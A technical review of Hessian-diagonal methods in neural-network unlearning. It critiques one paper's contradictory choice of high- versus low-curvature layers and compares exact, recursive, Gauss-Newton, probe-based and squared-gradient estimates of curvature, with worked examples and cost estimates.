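Malekmohammadi and colleagues are inconsistent about whether to update the parameters with the largest or smallest Hessian diagonal entries. They favour the largest entries in the abstract, and in the experimental setup they write that they update the layer with the largest average entry. But in the method section they propose updating the parameters with the smallest entries, in the results they report that the layer with the smallest average gave the biggest improvement, and in the conclusion they again recommend the lowest sharpness. This is more than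 a slip in the abstract, because the setup describes how they chose the layer.

Malekmohammadi and colleagues posted the paper on 8 April 2025 and revised it on 24 April, but the revised abstract has "largest" and the contradiction remains. No later version had appeared by January 2026. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025) has a similar title but examines how a training method that seeks flat minima behaves when it is used for unlearning.

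The experiments used two image classifiers, a small network with 28,938 parameters for handwritten digits and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Each had 50,000 training images. Malekmohammadi and colleagues gave 2,500 of them wrong labels, or 5,000 in one test, either all in one class or spread across classes. They averaged the Hessian diagonal within each layer, picked one layer and applied the first-order update to it, so the experiments tested a ranking of whole layers rather than single parameters.

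On the digits, they tried the update on each of the network's four layers. The third layer had the lowest average curvature, and updating it improved accuracy most. They write that this "proves" the parameters with the least sharpness are the most important to update. But a layer chosen at random would have had a one-in-four chance of being the best. Layers also differ in size and position in the network, and either could explain the result. Rescaling the weights could also change which layer has the lowest average curvature.

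The baselines on CIFAR-10 were the same update applied to the last layer and fine-tuning all parameters on the retain set. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out images.

| Wrong labels | Images tested | Fine-tuning | Last layer | Layer chosen by curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 in one class | The other nine classes | 82.12 | 85.34 | 86.71 |
| 2,500 in one class | The affected class | 72.02 | 74.31 | 75.61 |
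| 2,500 across classes | All classes | 84.02 | 85.21 | 86.71 |
| 5,000 across classes | All classes | 83.04 | 84.34 | 85.60 |

The chosen layer did best every time, beating the last layer by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points. These differences are small relative to the reported spreads for the two methods, which range from 0.65 to 1.2 points. The table omits the accuracy before unlearning and after retraining, so it doesn't show how much of the damage each method repaired.

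A more important limitation is that Malekmohammadi and colleagues did not update a randomly chosen layer of the ResNet-18 as a control, so the gain might come from avoiding the last layer and have nothing to do with curvature. We also can't tell whether the results support choosing large or small curvature, because they describe the chosen layer as having the largest average curvature in the setup and the smallest in the method section.

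Malekmohammadi and colleagues first justify their choice using the second-order update of Warnecke and colleagues, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian and so takes larger steps in flat parameters. They infer that updating only the flattest parameters closely approximates updating all of them and avoids the heavy computation of inverting the full Hessian.

This argument leaves out the gradient, the only part of the formula that is specific to the forget set. The ranking by full-data curvature is the same whichever training examples the developer wants to remove. If we swap the two curvatures of parameter c, so that the retain set contributes 0.1 and the forget set 0.01, the full curvature is still 0.11 and c is still the flattest parameter, but its shift falls from 0.909 to 0.091. Full-data curvature alone therefore cannot identify the parameters that depend on particular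 data.

This argument also doesn't match the experiments, which used the first-order update. That update has no inverse Hessian, so it doesn't give flat parameters larger steps. Low curvature might still help by making a step of fixed size less likely to overshoot the minimum. That would make flat layers safer to change, but it wouldn't mean they hold the effect of the wrong labels.

The second justification is resistance to relearning attacks, in which someone fine-tunes an unlearned model on a few of the forgotten examples to bring the knowledge back. Malekmohammadi and colleagues therefore want the unlearned model to be in a wide minimum of the forgetting objective, the loss that unlearning tries to reduce. They argue that a parameter in a wide minimum of the training loss cannot also be in a wide minimum of the forgetting objective, so unlearning needs to change these flat parameters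 first.

The premise is false in general. Leaving aside the separate term for the retain set, their forgetting objective for deletion is the forget-set loss with its sign reversed. Reversing the sign of a loss reverses the sign of its curvature but doesn't change the magnitude. If f and r are both positive and their sum is small, f must be small too, so the parameter has little curvature in either objective. In the example, c has the lowest curvature in the training loss and the lowest in magnitude in the forgetting objective.

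The argument also fits label correction poorly. In label correction, the forgetting objective is the loss with the corrected label minus the loss with the wrong one. For the logarithmic loss, this equals the network's raw score for the wrong label minus its raw score for the correct one. That difference can fall without limit, so the objective generally has no minimum without the retain-set term. A relearning attack could have tested the conclusion directly, but the experiments measured only accuracy.

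Both justifications favour the smallest entries, so the paper offers no theoretical support for the claim in its own abstract.

### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Research on memorisation provides better evidence that low curvature can matter. Earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorised example curves sharply. Building on this, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that the sharp directions differ between memorised examples, so each looks flat when curvature is averaged over the training data. Directions that many examples use keep a moderate average curvature.

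For instance, suppose one parameter has a curvature of 100 on one training example and zero on 9,999 others, so its average curvature is 0.01. Another parameter has a curvature of 1 on every example. The first parameter is the obvious one to look at when removing the example where its curvature is 100. Its curvature is much larger than the second parameter's on the forget set and much smaller on the full training set, so both rules pick it.

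Merullo and colleagues tested the idea on an image classifier with 86 million parameters. They gave 10% of its training images random labels, which the model could learn only by memorising them. They then split some of its weight matrices into components, each a fixed pattern of changes across a whole matrix, and estimated the average curvature along each one. After they removed the low-curvature components from two layers, the model repeated the wrong label for 3.5% of the mislabelled images, down from 81.6%, and gave the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

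An edit that kept only the strongest components of the same matrices, judged by the weights alone, came fairly close to the results of the curvature-based edit. It also reduced the repeated wrong labels to 3.5%, but recovered the true label for only 58.9% of the images and raised accuracy on new ones to 67.8%. Curvature therefore improved the selection, but most of the memorised labels could be suppressed without it.

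These results are about directions that combine many weights. A single weight can contribute to both flat and sharp directions, so the results don't show that choosing the weights with the smallest Hessian diagonal entries would work equally well.

The low-curvature components also contained more than memorised examples. Removing them from a language model with 7 billion parameters cut word-for-word recitation of a set of memorised training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. Scores stayed at 95% to 106% of their original level on logical reasoning, but fell to 66–74% on arithmetic and 74–86% on recalling facts without a source text. The model lost uncommon facts, such as who runs a given company, much more often than common ones. Merullo and colleagues computed the components without a forget set, so the edit would be the same whichever passage a developer wanted the model to forget.

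## Computing the Hessian diagonal of a trained network

The small examples so far supplied the second derivatives. Computing them for a real network takes from a few seconds to more than a year, depending on the method. The arithmetic below uses the ResNet-18 with 11,181,642 parameters and a training set of 50,000 images, split into 391 batches of up to 128. It assumes that computing the gradient on one batch takes 5 milliseconds.

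### One product per parameter

Training software computes gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss through the layers and reuses each layer's results in the layer below. The same software can multiply the Hessian by any vector v without storing the Hessian. It computes the gradient, multiplies each entry by the matching entry of v, adds the products, and uses backpropagation again to compute the gradient of that sum. The result is the Hessian-vector product Hv, which has one entry per parameter. In *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall*, Podorozhny (2026) estimates that this takes about as long as computing two gradients, which would be 10 milliseconds per batch here.

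If v has a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else, Hv is column i of the Hessian, and its ith entry is the second derivative of the loss with respect to parameter i. The program keeps that entry, discards the other 11,181,641 and repeats the process for the next parameter. At 10 milliseconds each, the 11,181,642 products take about 31 hours for a single batch. The Hessian of the total loss is the sum of the Hessians of all the batches, so the whole training set would take about 500 days.

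More processors can share the work, but the total grows with the square of the network's size, because a network twice as large needs twice as many Hessian-vector products and each takes about twice as long. Podorozhny computed exact Hessians only for small test problems, the largest a network with about 35,000 parameters. For bigger networks, up to 91.4 million parameters, Podorozhny used only Hessian-vector products. The one-at-a-time method is mainly useful for checking faster methods on small networks.

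### Passing curvature back through the layers

Backpropagation computes all the first derivatives in one backward pass. In 1988 Sue Becker and Yann Le Cun proposed doing the same for second derivatives, and Le Cun and colleagues used a similar recursion to compute their pruning scores.

Let a be the weighted sum that a unit receives, and let x be the signal that arrives through one of its weights. Moving the weight by d moves the sum by xd. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the weight is therefore

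h(weight) = x² h(a),

where h(a) is the second derivative with respect to the sum. This step is exact. The hard part is finding h(a), because the unit's output feeds every unit in the next layer and a change in a moves all of their sums at once. If the unit's output rises one for one with a and passes to the next layer through weights w₁, w₂ and so on, then

h(a) = Σₖ Σₘ wₖ wₘ hₖₘ,

where hₖₘ is the second derivative with respect to the sums of units k and m in the next layer. For smoothly curved units such as tanh, the formula also includes the square of the unit's slope and a term for the unit's own curvature.

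The double sum makes the computation grow with the square of the layer's width. Becker and Le Cun kept only the terms in which k and m are the same unit, so a sweep for the second derivatives takes about as much computation as a sweep for the gradient.

The omitted terms can matter a lot. Suppose a classifier gives three categories the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The second derivative of the logarithmic loss with respect to each raw score is q − q², where q is that category's probability, so the three values are 0.21, 0.16 and 0.09. The mixed second derivative for two different scores is minus the product of their probabilities. Suppose also that a unit feeds into all three scores with weights of 1. Raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, so the unit's true curvature is zero. In the full sum, the single-score terms contribute 0.46 and the pairs, each counted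 twice, contribute −0.46. The recursion leaves out the pairs, so it returns 0.46 instead of zero.

Elsayed, Farrahi and colleagues refined this recursion in *Revisiting Scalable Hessian Diagonal Approximations for Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their method, HesScale, starts from the exact values q − q² at the last layer, where Becker and Le Cun used an approximation. The second derivatives are therefore exact for the last layer's weights, and errors begin in the layer before it.

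Elsayed and colleagues trained a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 32 tanh units, one example at a time. They measured each method's error as the sum of absolute differences from the exact diagonal, averaged over 1,000 examples, and repeated the test from 40 random starts. HesScale had the smallest error, beating the original recursion, squared gradients, the exact Gauss-Newton diagonal, and two random estimators, even when these averaged 50 samples. The 2022 paper *HesScale* had reported the same result on a smaller network with randomly generated data.

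The sum of absolute differences depends mostly on the large entries, so a low total doesn't guarantee that parameters with similar curvatures are ranked correctly. The networks were also tiny. Unlearning always starts from a trained network, and training can make the omitted terms larger relative to the diagonal. Elsayed and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers on handwritten characters. For each layer, they divided the size of the diagonal of the matrix of second derivatives hₖₘ by the size of the whole matrix, where size is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Before training, the ratio was between 0.89 and 0.94 in all four layers. After training, it was 0.75, 0.54, 0.81 and 0.98. They describe all these matrices as diagonally dominant, and a random matrix of the same size has a ratio of only 0.09. But a ratio of 0.54 means that about 71% of the sum of squares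 lies off the diagonal, in the terms that the recursion omits.

HesScale takes little compute. In timing tests, a training step with it took on average about twice as long as one with Adam, a standard training algorithm that uses only gradients. A step with a single random probe, described below, took three times as long as one with Adam.

### Curvature from the network's outputs

*BackPACK* (Dangel, Kunstner and Hennig, 2019) extends PyTorch to compute the diagonal of the Gauss-Newton matrix, which Laurent and colleagues used in their pruning scores.

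Suppose a small move of one parameter changes the raw score for category k at the rate Jₖ. With the logarithmic loss, the parameter's Gauss-Newton entry for one example is

Σₖ qₖJₖ² − (Σₖ qₖJₖ)².

This is the variance of the rates Jₖ when we draw the category k from the model's probabilities. A parameter has curvature only if it moves the scores relative to each other, so the unit in the last example correctly gets zero. The entry is also small when the model gives one category a probability near 1. If a parameter affects only one raw score, at a rate of 1, its curvature is 0.21 when that category has probability 0.7 and about 0.001 when it has probability 0.999. As a classifier becomes more confident on its training pictures, their curvature shrinks, including that of pictures in a future forget set.

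To compute the entries for all parameters at once, BackPACK splits the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the outputs into one column per category. It sends each column back through the network as if it were a gradient, then squares the results and adds them up. This takes about one backward pass per category.

This gives the exact Hessian diagonal for many image classifiers because they use ReLU activations. A ReLU is piecewise linear, so the network's outputs are piecewise linear in any single weight, and all the curvature along that weight comes from the loss. Dangel and colleagues state the result for any network with piecewise linear activation functions. If the loss is also convex in the outputs, as the logarithmic loss is, no diagonal entry can be negative. This rules out the negative forget-set curvatures that would make a ratio hard to interpret.

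The equality fails if the network contains smoothly curved activation functions. When Dangel and colleagues added one sigmoid (S-shaped) activation before the last layer of a small classifier, computing the exact Hessian diagonal took about ten times as long as computing the Gauss-Newton diagonal. Most language models use smooth activation functions, so their Gauss-Newton diagonal only approximates the Hessian diagonal.

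The time and memory needed to compute the exact Gauss-Newton diagonal depend mostly on the number of categories. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, computing the gradient of a network with 1.4 million parameters took less than 20 milliseconds per batch. Computing the exact diagonal took about a hundred times as long, or up to two seconds. When Dangel and colleagues tried to train this network with the exact diagonal, they ran out of memory.

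Memory is a problem because the program has to square the results for each example separately before adding them up. The largest layers of ResNet-18 have about 2.4 million weights each, so with ten categories and a batch of 128, a straightforward implementation would need about 12 gigabytes for one such layer. Smaller batches solve this but slow the computation somewhat. The first release of BackPACK did not support residual networks such as ResNet-18. It also restricted batch normalisation, which mixes the examples in a batch.

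BackPACK also has a sampled version, which draws one label per example at random from the model's predicted probabilities and backpropagates a single column. This gives the same diagonal on average. The method averages the squares of ordinary gradients, so the result estimates the Fisher diagonal. The extra computation is much less than two backward passes, regardless of the number of categories. In a training test on CIFAR-10, the sampled and exact diagonals worked about equally well. But a training run uses thousands of fresh estimates, whose errors tend to cancel, whereas an unlearning method may rank the parameters only once.

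### Random probes

A third approach works for any network that the software can differentiate twice. Asante, Chang and Li (2026), in *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models*, credit it to a 2007 paper by Bekas, Kokiopoulou and Saad. The program tosses a fair coin for every parameter to make a vector z of plus and minus ones, which is the probe. It computes Hz and multiplies the result by z, entry by entry. For parameter i this gives

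zᵢ(Hz)ᵢ = Hᵢᵢ + Σ Hᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ,

where the sum covers all the other parameters j. The first term is the diagonal entry we want, because zᵢ² is always 1. The products zᵢzⱼ are equally likely to be +1 and −1, so the sum is zero on average and the estimate is right on average.

To find the variance, square the sum. Each term on its own contributes Hᵢⱼ², because (zᵢzⱼ)² is 1. The products of two different terms, for parameters j and k, contain zⱼzₖ and average out to zero. Averaging s independent probes divides the variance by s, so

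variance of entry i = (1/s) Σ Hᵢⱼ².

The noise in a parameter's score therefore comes from its interactions with other parameters. If no parameters interact, a single probe recovers the whole diagonal exactly, as *Monte Carlo Methods for Estimating the Diagonal of a Real Symmetric Matrix* (2022) points out.

A Hessian for three parameters shows what this noise does to a ranking:

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
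|---|---|---|---|
| **Parameter 1** | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **Parameter 2** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Parameter 3** | 4 | 0 | 10 |

The true curvatures are 2, 3 and 10. Parameter 2 has no interactions, so every probe gives it a score of 3. The score for parameter 1 is 2 + 4z₁z₃, which is either 6 or −2. Half of all probes therefore rank parameter 1 above parameter 2, and the other half give it a negative curvature, although this Hessian curves upwards in every direction. More probes reduce the noise slowly:

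| Probes | Standard deviation for parameter 1 | Chance of ranking it above parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 31% |
| 16 | 1 | 11% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 2% |

With 64 probes, two standard deviations equal the true gap of 1. If the curvature of parameter 2 were 2.1 instead of 3, the gap would be 0.1 and the same confidence would take 6,400 probes.

The noise also biases which parameters are selected. If a developer picks the top 1% of a noisy list, some parameters will be included only because their scores happened to come out too high, and most of these will be parameters with strong interactions.

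Podorozhny corrects for a related error when measuring how much of a Hessian lies on the diagonal. The squares of the true curvatures above add up to 113, but the squares of the estimates from one probe add up to 145 on average, because the interactions also contribute to the estimates. Subtracting the expected excess corrects the total but can't show which individual entries are wrong.

### How many probes a whole network needs

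Baston and Nakatsukasa (2022), in *Stochastic diagonal estimation*, worked out how many probes are enough for a given accuracy. With random signs, 2 ln(2/0.05)/0.1² ≈ 740 probes are enough to keep the error in one entry within a tenth of the standard deviation of a single probe, with 95% confidence. To guarantee this for all 11,181,642 entries at once, we multiply the number inside the logarithm by 11,181,642, which raises the number of probes to only about 4,000.

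Running 4,000 probes through all 391 batches would take more than four hours. Asante and colleagues instead draw a new probe for each batch, so averaging over the data also averages over probes. One pass through the training set then takes about four seconds and uses 391 probes. At best this is as accurate as running 391 probes through all the data, and it is less accurate if the interactions differ between batches.

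However, these guarantees measure the error relative to a parameter's interactions, which may be far larger than its own curvature. When a Hessian has no negative curvature, the variance from one probe can be as high as the parameter's own diagonal entry times the sum of all the other diagonal entries. In that worst case, the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the parameter's entry, so the smallest entries can have the largest relative error. This is a problem for any method that looks for the parameters with the least curvature.

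Malekmohammadi and colleagues write that computing the Hessian diagonal takes O(p) time, where p is the number of parameters. This is true of one probe on one batch, but the total work for a probe estimate is also proportional to the number of examples and the number of probes, and the number of probes depends on the accuracy required. They don't name their method or give a number of probes, number of passes over the data or target accuracy. The exact diagonal can be computed in O(p) time for a ReLU classifier with a fixed number of categories, but for networks in general the known exact methods take time proportional to p².

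Malekmohammadi and colleagues averaged the diagonal over each layer, which makes the claim more reasonable in their case. Errors in individual entries largely cancel in an average over thousands or millions of parameters, so a few probes may be enough to rank layers but far too few to rank individual parameters.

### A bound on the total error

Asante and colleagues proved a result that might seem to remove the problem for large networks. It concerns the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along a special set of directions that don't interact. Suppose that the eigenvalues, in order of size, shrink at least as fast as λ₁/k^α, where λ₁ is the largest, k is the position in the list and α is greater than ½. The variances of all the diagonal estimates then add up to at most

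(1/s) λ₁² ζ(2α),

where ζ(2α) is the sum 1 + 1/2^(2α) + 1/3^(2α) + …, which is about 1.64 when α = 1. The number of parameters doesn't appear in this bound. To check the assumption, they computed part of the Hessian of Llama 2-7B, a language model, and found that most of its eigenvalues followed the pattern. They included only 128 values per weight matrix and ignored interactions between layers.

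The bound limits the total error, but the typical diagonal entry also shrinks as the network grows. If the kth largest eigenvalue of the ResNet-18's Hessian were 100/k, the eigenvalues would add up to about 1,680. The diagonal entries have the same sum, so the average entry would be about 0.00015. If every diagonal entry had this value, estimates from 100 probes would have a standard deviation of about 0.0038, which is 25 times the entry, even though the total variance would be within the bound. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the entry would take about 6.5 million probes, more than half the number of products in the exact calculation.

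Curvature in real networks is uneven, which makes the largest entries easier to identify. A parameter with a thousand times the average curvature may stand out after a few hundred probes. But the bound doesn't guarantee that the small entries will be ranked correctly, or that a cut-off will correctly separate parameters with similar curvature.

Asante and colleagues also prove a guarantee on the relative error of the diagonal as a whole, and this one does depend on the number of parameters. For a Hessian of this size with no negative curvature and α = 1, it requires about 73 billion probes to bring the error within 10% with 95% confidence, some 6,500 times as many products as computing every entry exactly. The guarantee covers the worst case, so fewer probes may well be enough in practice, but it can't be used to justify a small number.

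### Language models

Computing a Hessian-vector product Hz by backpropagation is difficult for language models because it requires keeping the whole gradient calculation in memory. Asante and colleagues avoid this by computing two ordinary gradients, one with the parameters moved slightly along z and one with them moved the opposite way. The difference between the gradients, divided by the distance between the two points, approximates Hz.

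Second, the size of the move has to suit the computer's arithmetic. If the move is too large, higher derivatives distort the result, and if it is too small, rounding destroys it. By the formula in the paper, keeping the rounding error within 1% of the move requires a move of about 0.0006% of a parameter's value in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the move would have to be about 39%, which is too large. The calculation therefore needs more precise arithmetic than the model normally uses.

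Asante and colleagues applied the estimator to Llama 2-7B, which has 6.74 billion parameters. They rewrote each weight matrix as a sum of fixed patterns, each multiplied by a coefficient, and estimated second derivatives for the coefficients instead of the weights. The model has roughly 0.9 million coefficients, and in each round of pruning they examined only those they were likely to remove. This diagonal is shorter than the one for ResNet-18, although Llama 2-7B is about 600 times as large.

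The estimates were still useful for pruning. The uncompressed model solved 66.4% of a set of school mathematics problems. After compression to 0.51 billion parameters, it solved 35.0%, compared with 27.7% for a version compressed to 0.49 billion by scoring the patterns on their gradients alone. Even a noisy second derivative can therefore improve a selection, at least for whole patterns and with further training between rounds of pruning.

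A single probe of the full Hessian diagonal is feasible for a model of this size. It would take two gradients per batch and about 27 gigabytes to store the result. The obstacle is the number of probes needed to rank billions of small entries correctly.

### One calculation for the training set and one for each forget set

The developer needs to compute the diagonal for the whole training set only once, when training ends, and can store it with the model. When a deletion request arrives, the developer computes only the diagonal for the forget set. Second derivatives of summed losses add, so subtracting the forget-set diagonal from the stored one gives the retain-set diagonal without another pass over the retained data.

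A forget set is usually small, which makes it quick to process but makes probes much less accurate. For a single example and a classifier with two categories, the Gauss-Newton matrix is one vector multiplied by itself, so its entries are Hᵢⱼ = vᵢvⱼ. This is the worst case for probe noise. If all the vᵢ are about the same size, the standard deviation of one probe is about 3,300 times the entry it estimates (3,300 is roughly the square root of the number of parameters). With 100 examples and ten categories, the matrix has up to 900 independent directions. If the parameters have equal curvature, the standard deviation is still at least 111 times the entry, and reducing the error to 10% would take more than a million probes. Elsayed and colleagues measured errors on one example at a time, which probably helps explain why random probes did so badly in their tests.

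The table gives the estimated time for each method on the ResNet-18. The estimates combine the assumed 5 milliseconds per gradient with the relative running times measured on smaller networks. They leave out the extra time needed to work in small batches when memory is short.

| Method | Forget set of 100 images | Whole training set | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product per parameter | 31 hours | 500 days | Rounding |
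| HesScale | 0.01 seconds | 4 seconds | Omitted interactions between units |
| Exact Gauss-Newton diagonal | 0.05 seconds | 20 seconds | Smooth activation functions, if any |
| Sampled Gauss-Newton diagonal | 0.01 seconds | 4 seconds | Random choice of labels |
| 64 new probes per batch | 0.6 seconds | 4 minutes | Random signs on interactions between parameters |

For a ReLU classifier with ten categories, the exact Gauss-Newton diagonal is the best choice because it is faster to compute than an estimate from 64 probes and has no sampling noise. Probes make more sense for networks with smooth activation functions or very many possible outputs, such as language models, which choose among tens of thousands of word fragments.

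A ranking by full-data curvature, like that of Malekmohammadi and colleagues, doesn't have to be recalculated for each request, but methods that compare the forget set with the rest of the data have to compute the forget-set diagonal each time.

The stored diagonal also goes out of date, because it describes the loss at the parameter values where the developer computed it, and each unlearning edit changes those values. After many edits, or one large one, the developer has to recompute it, which requires still having the training data.

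## Squared gradients as a substitute for second derivatives

Many researchers describe their unlearning method as using the Hessian, but they square the gradients and average the squares instead of computing second derivatives. This takes only ordinary backpropagation, so it works on any network with standard software.

The justification comes from statistics, where the Fisher information matrix is both an average of squared gradients and a measure of curvature. The average matches the curvature only if the labels used to compute the gradients come from the model's own predictions. Many programs use the dataset's labels instead, and some average the gradients before squaring them. Either shortcut can change which parameters rank highest.

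### Splitting the Hessian

A parameter affects the loss through the network's raw scores, one for each category. As before, Jₖ is the rate at which moving the parameter changes the score for category k. Let Cₖ be the rate at which Jₖ itself changes. By the chain rule, the second derivative of the loss on one example is

h = Σₖ Σₘ Jₖ Lₖₘ Jₘ + Σₖ Lₖ Cₖ,

where Lₖ and Lₖₘ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. The double sum is the parameter's entry in the Gauss-Newton matrix. It contains the curvature of the loss but treats each score as a straight-line function of the parameter. The other sum is the remainder, which contains the curvature of the scores.

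Classifiers usually use the softmax function to turn scores into positive probabilities that add up to 1. With the logarithmic loss, also called cross-entropy, Lₖ is then qₖ − yₖ, where qₖ is the model's probability for category k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The remainder is therefore small if the predictions are close to the labels or if the scores are nearly linear in the parameter. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) prove a bound on the remainder that shrinks to zero as the prediction errors do.

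A good fit is less reassuring than this bound suggests, because the Gauss-Newton part shrinks along with the remainder. If a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the Gauss-Newton part is 0.0099 times J² and the remainder is −0.01 times C, where J and C now describe the difference between the two scores. At a probability of 0.999, both coefficients are about a tenth as large, so their ratio hardly changes.

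In ReLU networks, the remainder is zero on the diagonal, however badly the model fits. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (Botev, Ritter and Barber, 2017) shows that in feedforward ReLU networks it is also zero throughout the block of the Hessian that covers each layer's weights, so it affects only interactions between layers.

### Labels drawn from the model

To compute the Fisher diagonal, we draw a label c at random from the model's probabilities and find the gradient as if c were correct. For one parameter, this gradient is m − J꜀, where m = Σₖ qₖJₖ is the average rate. Averaging its square over all the labels the model might produce gives

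Σ꜀ q꜀ (J꜀ − m)².

This is the variance of the rates, which equals the Gauss-Newton entry. The remainder vanishes because the errors qₖ − yₖ average to zero when the labels follow the model's probabilities.

Kunstner and colleagues also warn that statisticians often call this quantity the "empirical Fisher" because its inputs come from a dataset. In machine learning, that name usually means the version whose labels also come from the dataset.

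### Labels taken from the dataset

The empirical Fisher diagonal replaces the average over possible labels with a single term, (Jᵧ − m)², where y is the label in the dataset. Suppose a two-class model gives that label a probability of p, and a parameter changes that label's score at a rate of 1 but doesn't affect the other score. The curvature is then p(1 − p), and the squared gradient is (1 − p)².

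| Probability of the dataset's label | Curvature | Squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

The example at 0.6 counts about 24 times as much as the one at 0.99 if we measure curvature, but 1,600 times as much if we square gradients. At 0.99, 99% of the curvature comes from the other label, which has a probability of only 0.01 but a squared gradient of 0.9801. The dataset never contains that label for this example, so the empirical version leaves out its contribution.

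The last row could be a mislabelled photograph the model has not memorised. Its squared gradient is 99 times its curvature. In a forget set of bad labels, the examples the model has learned least from may therefore dominate the scores.

These errors can cancel over many examples. If a model assigns its predicted labels a probability of 0.99 and is right 99% of the time, the average squared gradient is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9801 = 0.0099, which equals the curvature. But a network that has fitted its training pictures is right about them nearly every time, even where it assigns a probability of only 0.9. The errors are therefore least likely to cancel on the training data, which is the data that unlearning scores use.

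Kunstner and colleagues make the same objection in general terms. The empirical Fisher matrix approaches the Fisher matrix at a minimum only if the model can represent the true probabilities and has been trained on enough data for its size. They argue that large networks rarely meet both conditions.

High accuracy doesn't show that a model's assumptions hold. Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to artificial datasets, some of which violated those assumptions. In those cases, the empirical Fisher could be badly wrong even at the minimum of the loss, although the classifiers were at least 85% accurate. It was a good approximation when the assumptions held, even though accuracy was only 73%.

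### How closely the scores agree in practice

Kunstner and colleagues were mainly concerned with training, where the size of each entry affects the size of a step. A ranking depends only on the order of the scores, which doesn't change when every score is multiplied by the same positive number. The empirical Fisher could therefore be useful for ranking even if its scale is wrong.

Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) provide some support for this in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*. They computed the Hessian, the Fisher matrix and the empirical Fisher matrix exactly for small classifiers, using images shrunk to 7 by 7 grey pixels. Early in training the Hessian pointed in different directions from the other two, but all three soon became closely aligned. The Hessian and the Fisher matrix were also close in scale, while the empirical Fisher matrix was larger. Confident mistakes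 may explain its larger scale, since a few of them can outweigh many well-fitted examples.

The alignment measure depends mostly on the largest entries, so we can learn little from it about the order of the small ones. Thomas and colleagues also found large differences between the Fisher and empirical Fisher matrices in some models with low training loss.

More recent measurements suggest that squared gradients can exaggerate differences in curvature. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, measured both along the 1,000 sharpest directions of single fully connected layers and found that the average squared gradient grew as a power of the curvature. The exponent was about 1 for squared error but reached about 1.4 for the logarithmic loss. With an exponent of 1.4, a hundredfold difference in curvature becomes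 a roughly 630-fold difference in squared gradients.

A power law preserves the order within a layer. But in a network with several layers, the exponent fell towards the output, so ranking all parameters together could still misorder those from different layers. The directions also combine many weights, so individual parameters may not follow the same law.

### Squaring before or after averaging

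PyTorch normally returns one gradient for a whole batch. Squaring that gradient is fast, but it gives a different score from squaring each example's gradient and then averaging. If a parameter's gradients on two examples are +1 and −1, the average of their squares is 1, but the square of their average is 0.

Suppose the gradients for one parameter have mean μ and variance σ² across examples. The empirical Fisher diagonal is μ² + σ². With random batches of b examples, the squared batch gradient is on average

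μ² + σ²/b.

At a minimum of the training loss, the mean gradient μ is zero over the full training set, so the batch version is about 1/b of the empirical Fisher diagonal and ranks the parameters in the same order. On the forget set, μ may not be zero, and the two rankings can differ. Suppose one parameter's gradients on the forget set have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, while a second parameter's gradients are all 0.3. The empirical Fisher diagonal ranks the first parameter higher, at 1 against 0.09. With batches of 100, the first parameter's score falls to 0.01 while the second's stays at 0.09, so the second ranks higher.

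A forget set of 100 images may fit into one batch, in which case the score is the square of the average forget-set gradient. This score may be useful, since retraining moves parameters according to that gradient, but it doesn't measure curvature.

Batch size also affects comparisons between datasets. If a program uses batches of 10 for the forget set and 128 for the training set, the variance term shrinks less for the forget set, which can make every parameter look more specialised to that set than it is.

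Averaging the gradients before squaring them causes no bias if the labels are sampled from the model. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the squared total gradient then has the same average as the sum of the squared per-example gradients. This is because the labels are drawn independently for each example, which makes the products of different examples' gradients average to zero. The bias in the batch version therefore comes from using it with the dataset's labels.

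This bias can make a method ineffective. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) uses squared batch gradients in elastic weight consolidation, the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced to protect parameters important for an old task. When the scores were computed on a converged model, the penalty was about a ten-thousandth of the ordinary loss and had no effect. The paper therefore computed them at the tenth pass of each training phase, before convergence. This gives larger scores, but they describe parameter values that change as training continues. A stronger penalty might have fixed the scale without this drawback.

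### Results in continual learning

van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, tested how much the choice matters for elastic weight consolidation. A small ResNet-18 learned the ten categories of CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two categories each. The table gives the final accuracy over all tasks, averaged over 30 runs with its standard error, and the total training time. Each version has its best penalty strength.

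| Score | Accuracy, % | Time, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher diagonal, all labels | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 972 |
| Fisher diagonal, all labels, 500 examples | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 668 |
| Fisher diagonal, one sampled label | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 817 |
| Empirical Fisher diagonal | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 817 |
| Squared batch gradients, batches of 128 | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 627 |

Every version scored about 14 points higher than training without a penalty. The exact Fisher diagonal did best, and van de Ven describes its advantage as substantial. But its 1.6-point lead over the empirical version is only about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, if we treat the runs as independent. On an easier test with handwritten digits, the best accuracies were all between 98.9% and 99.1%.

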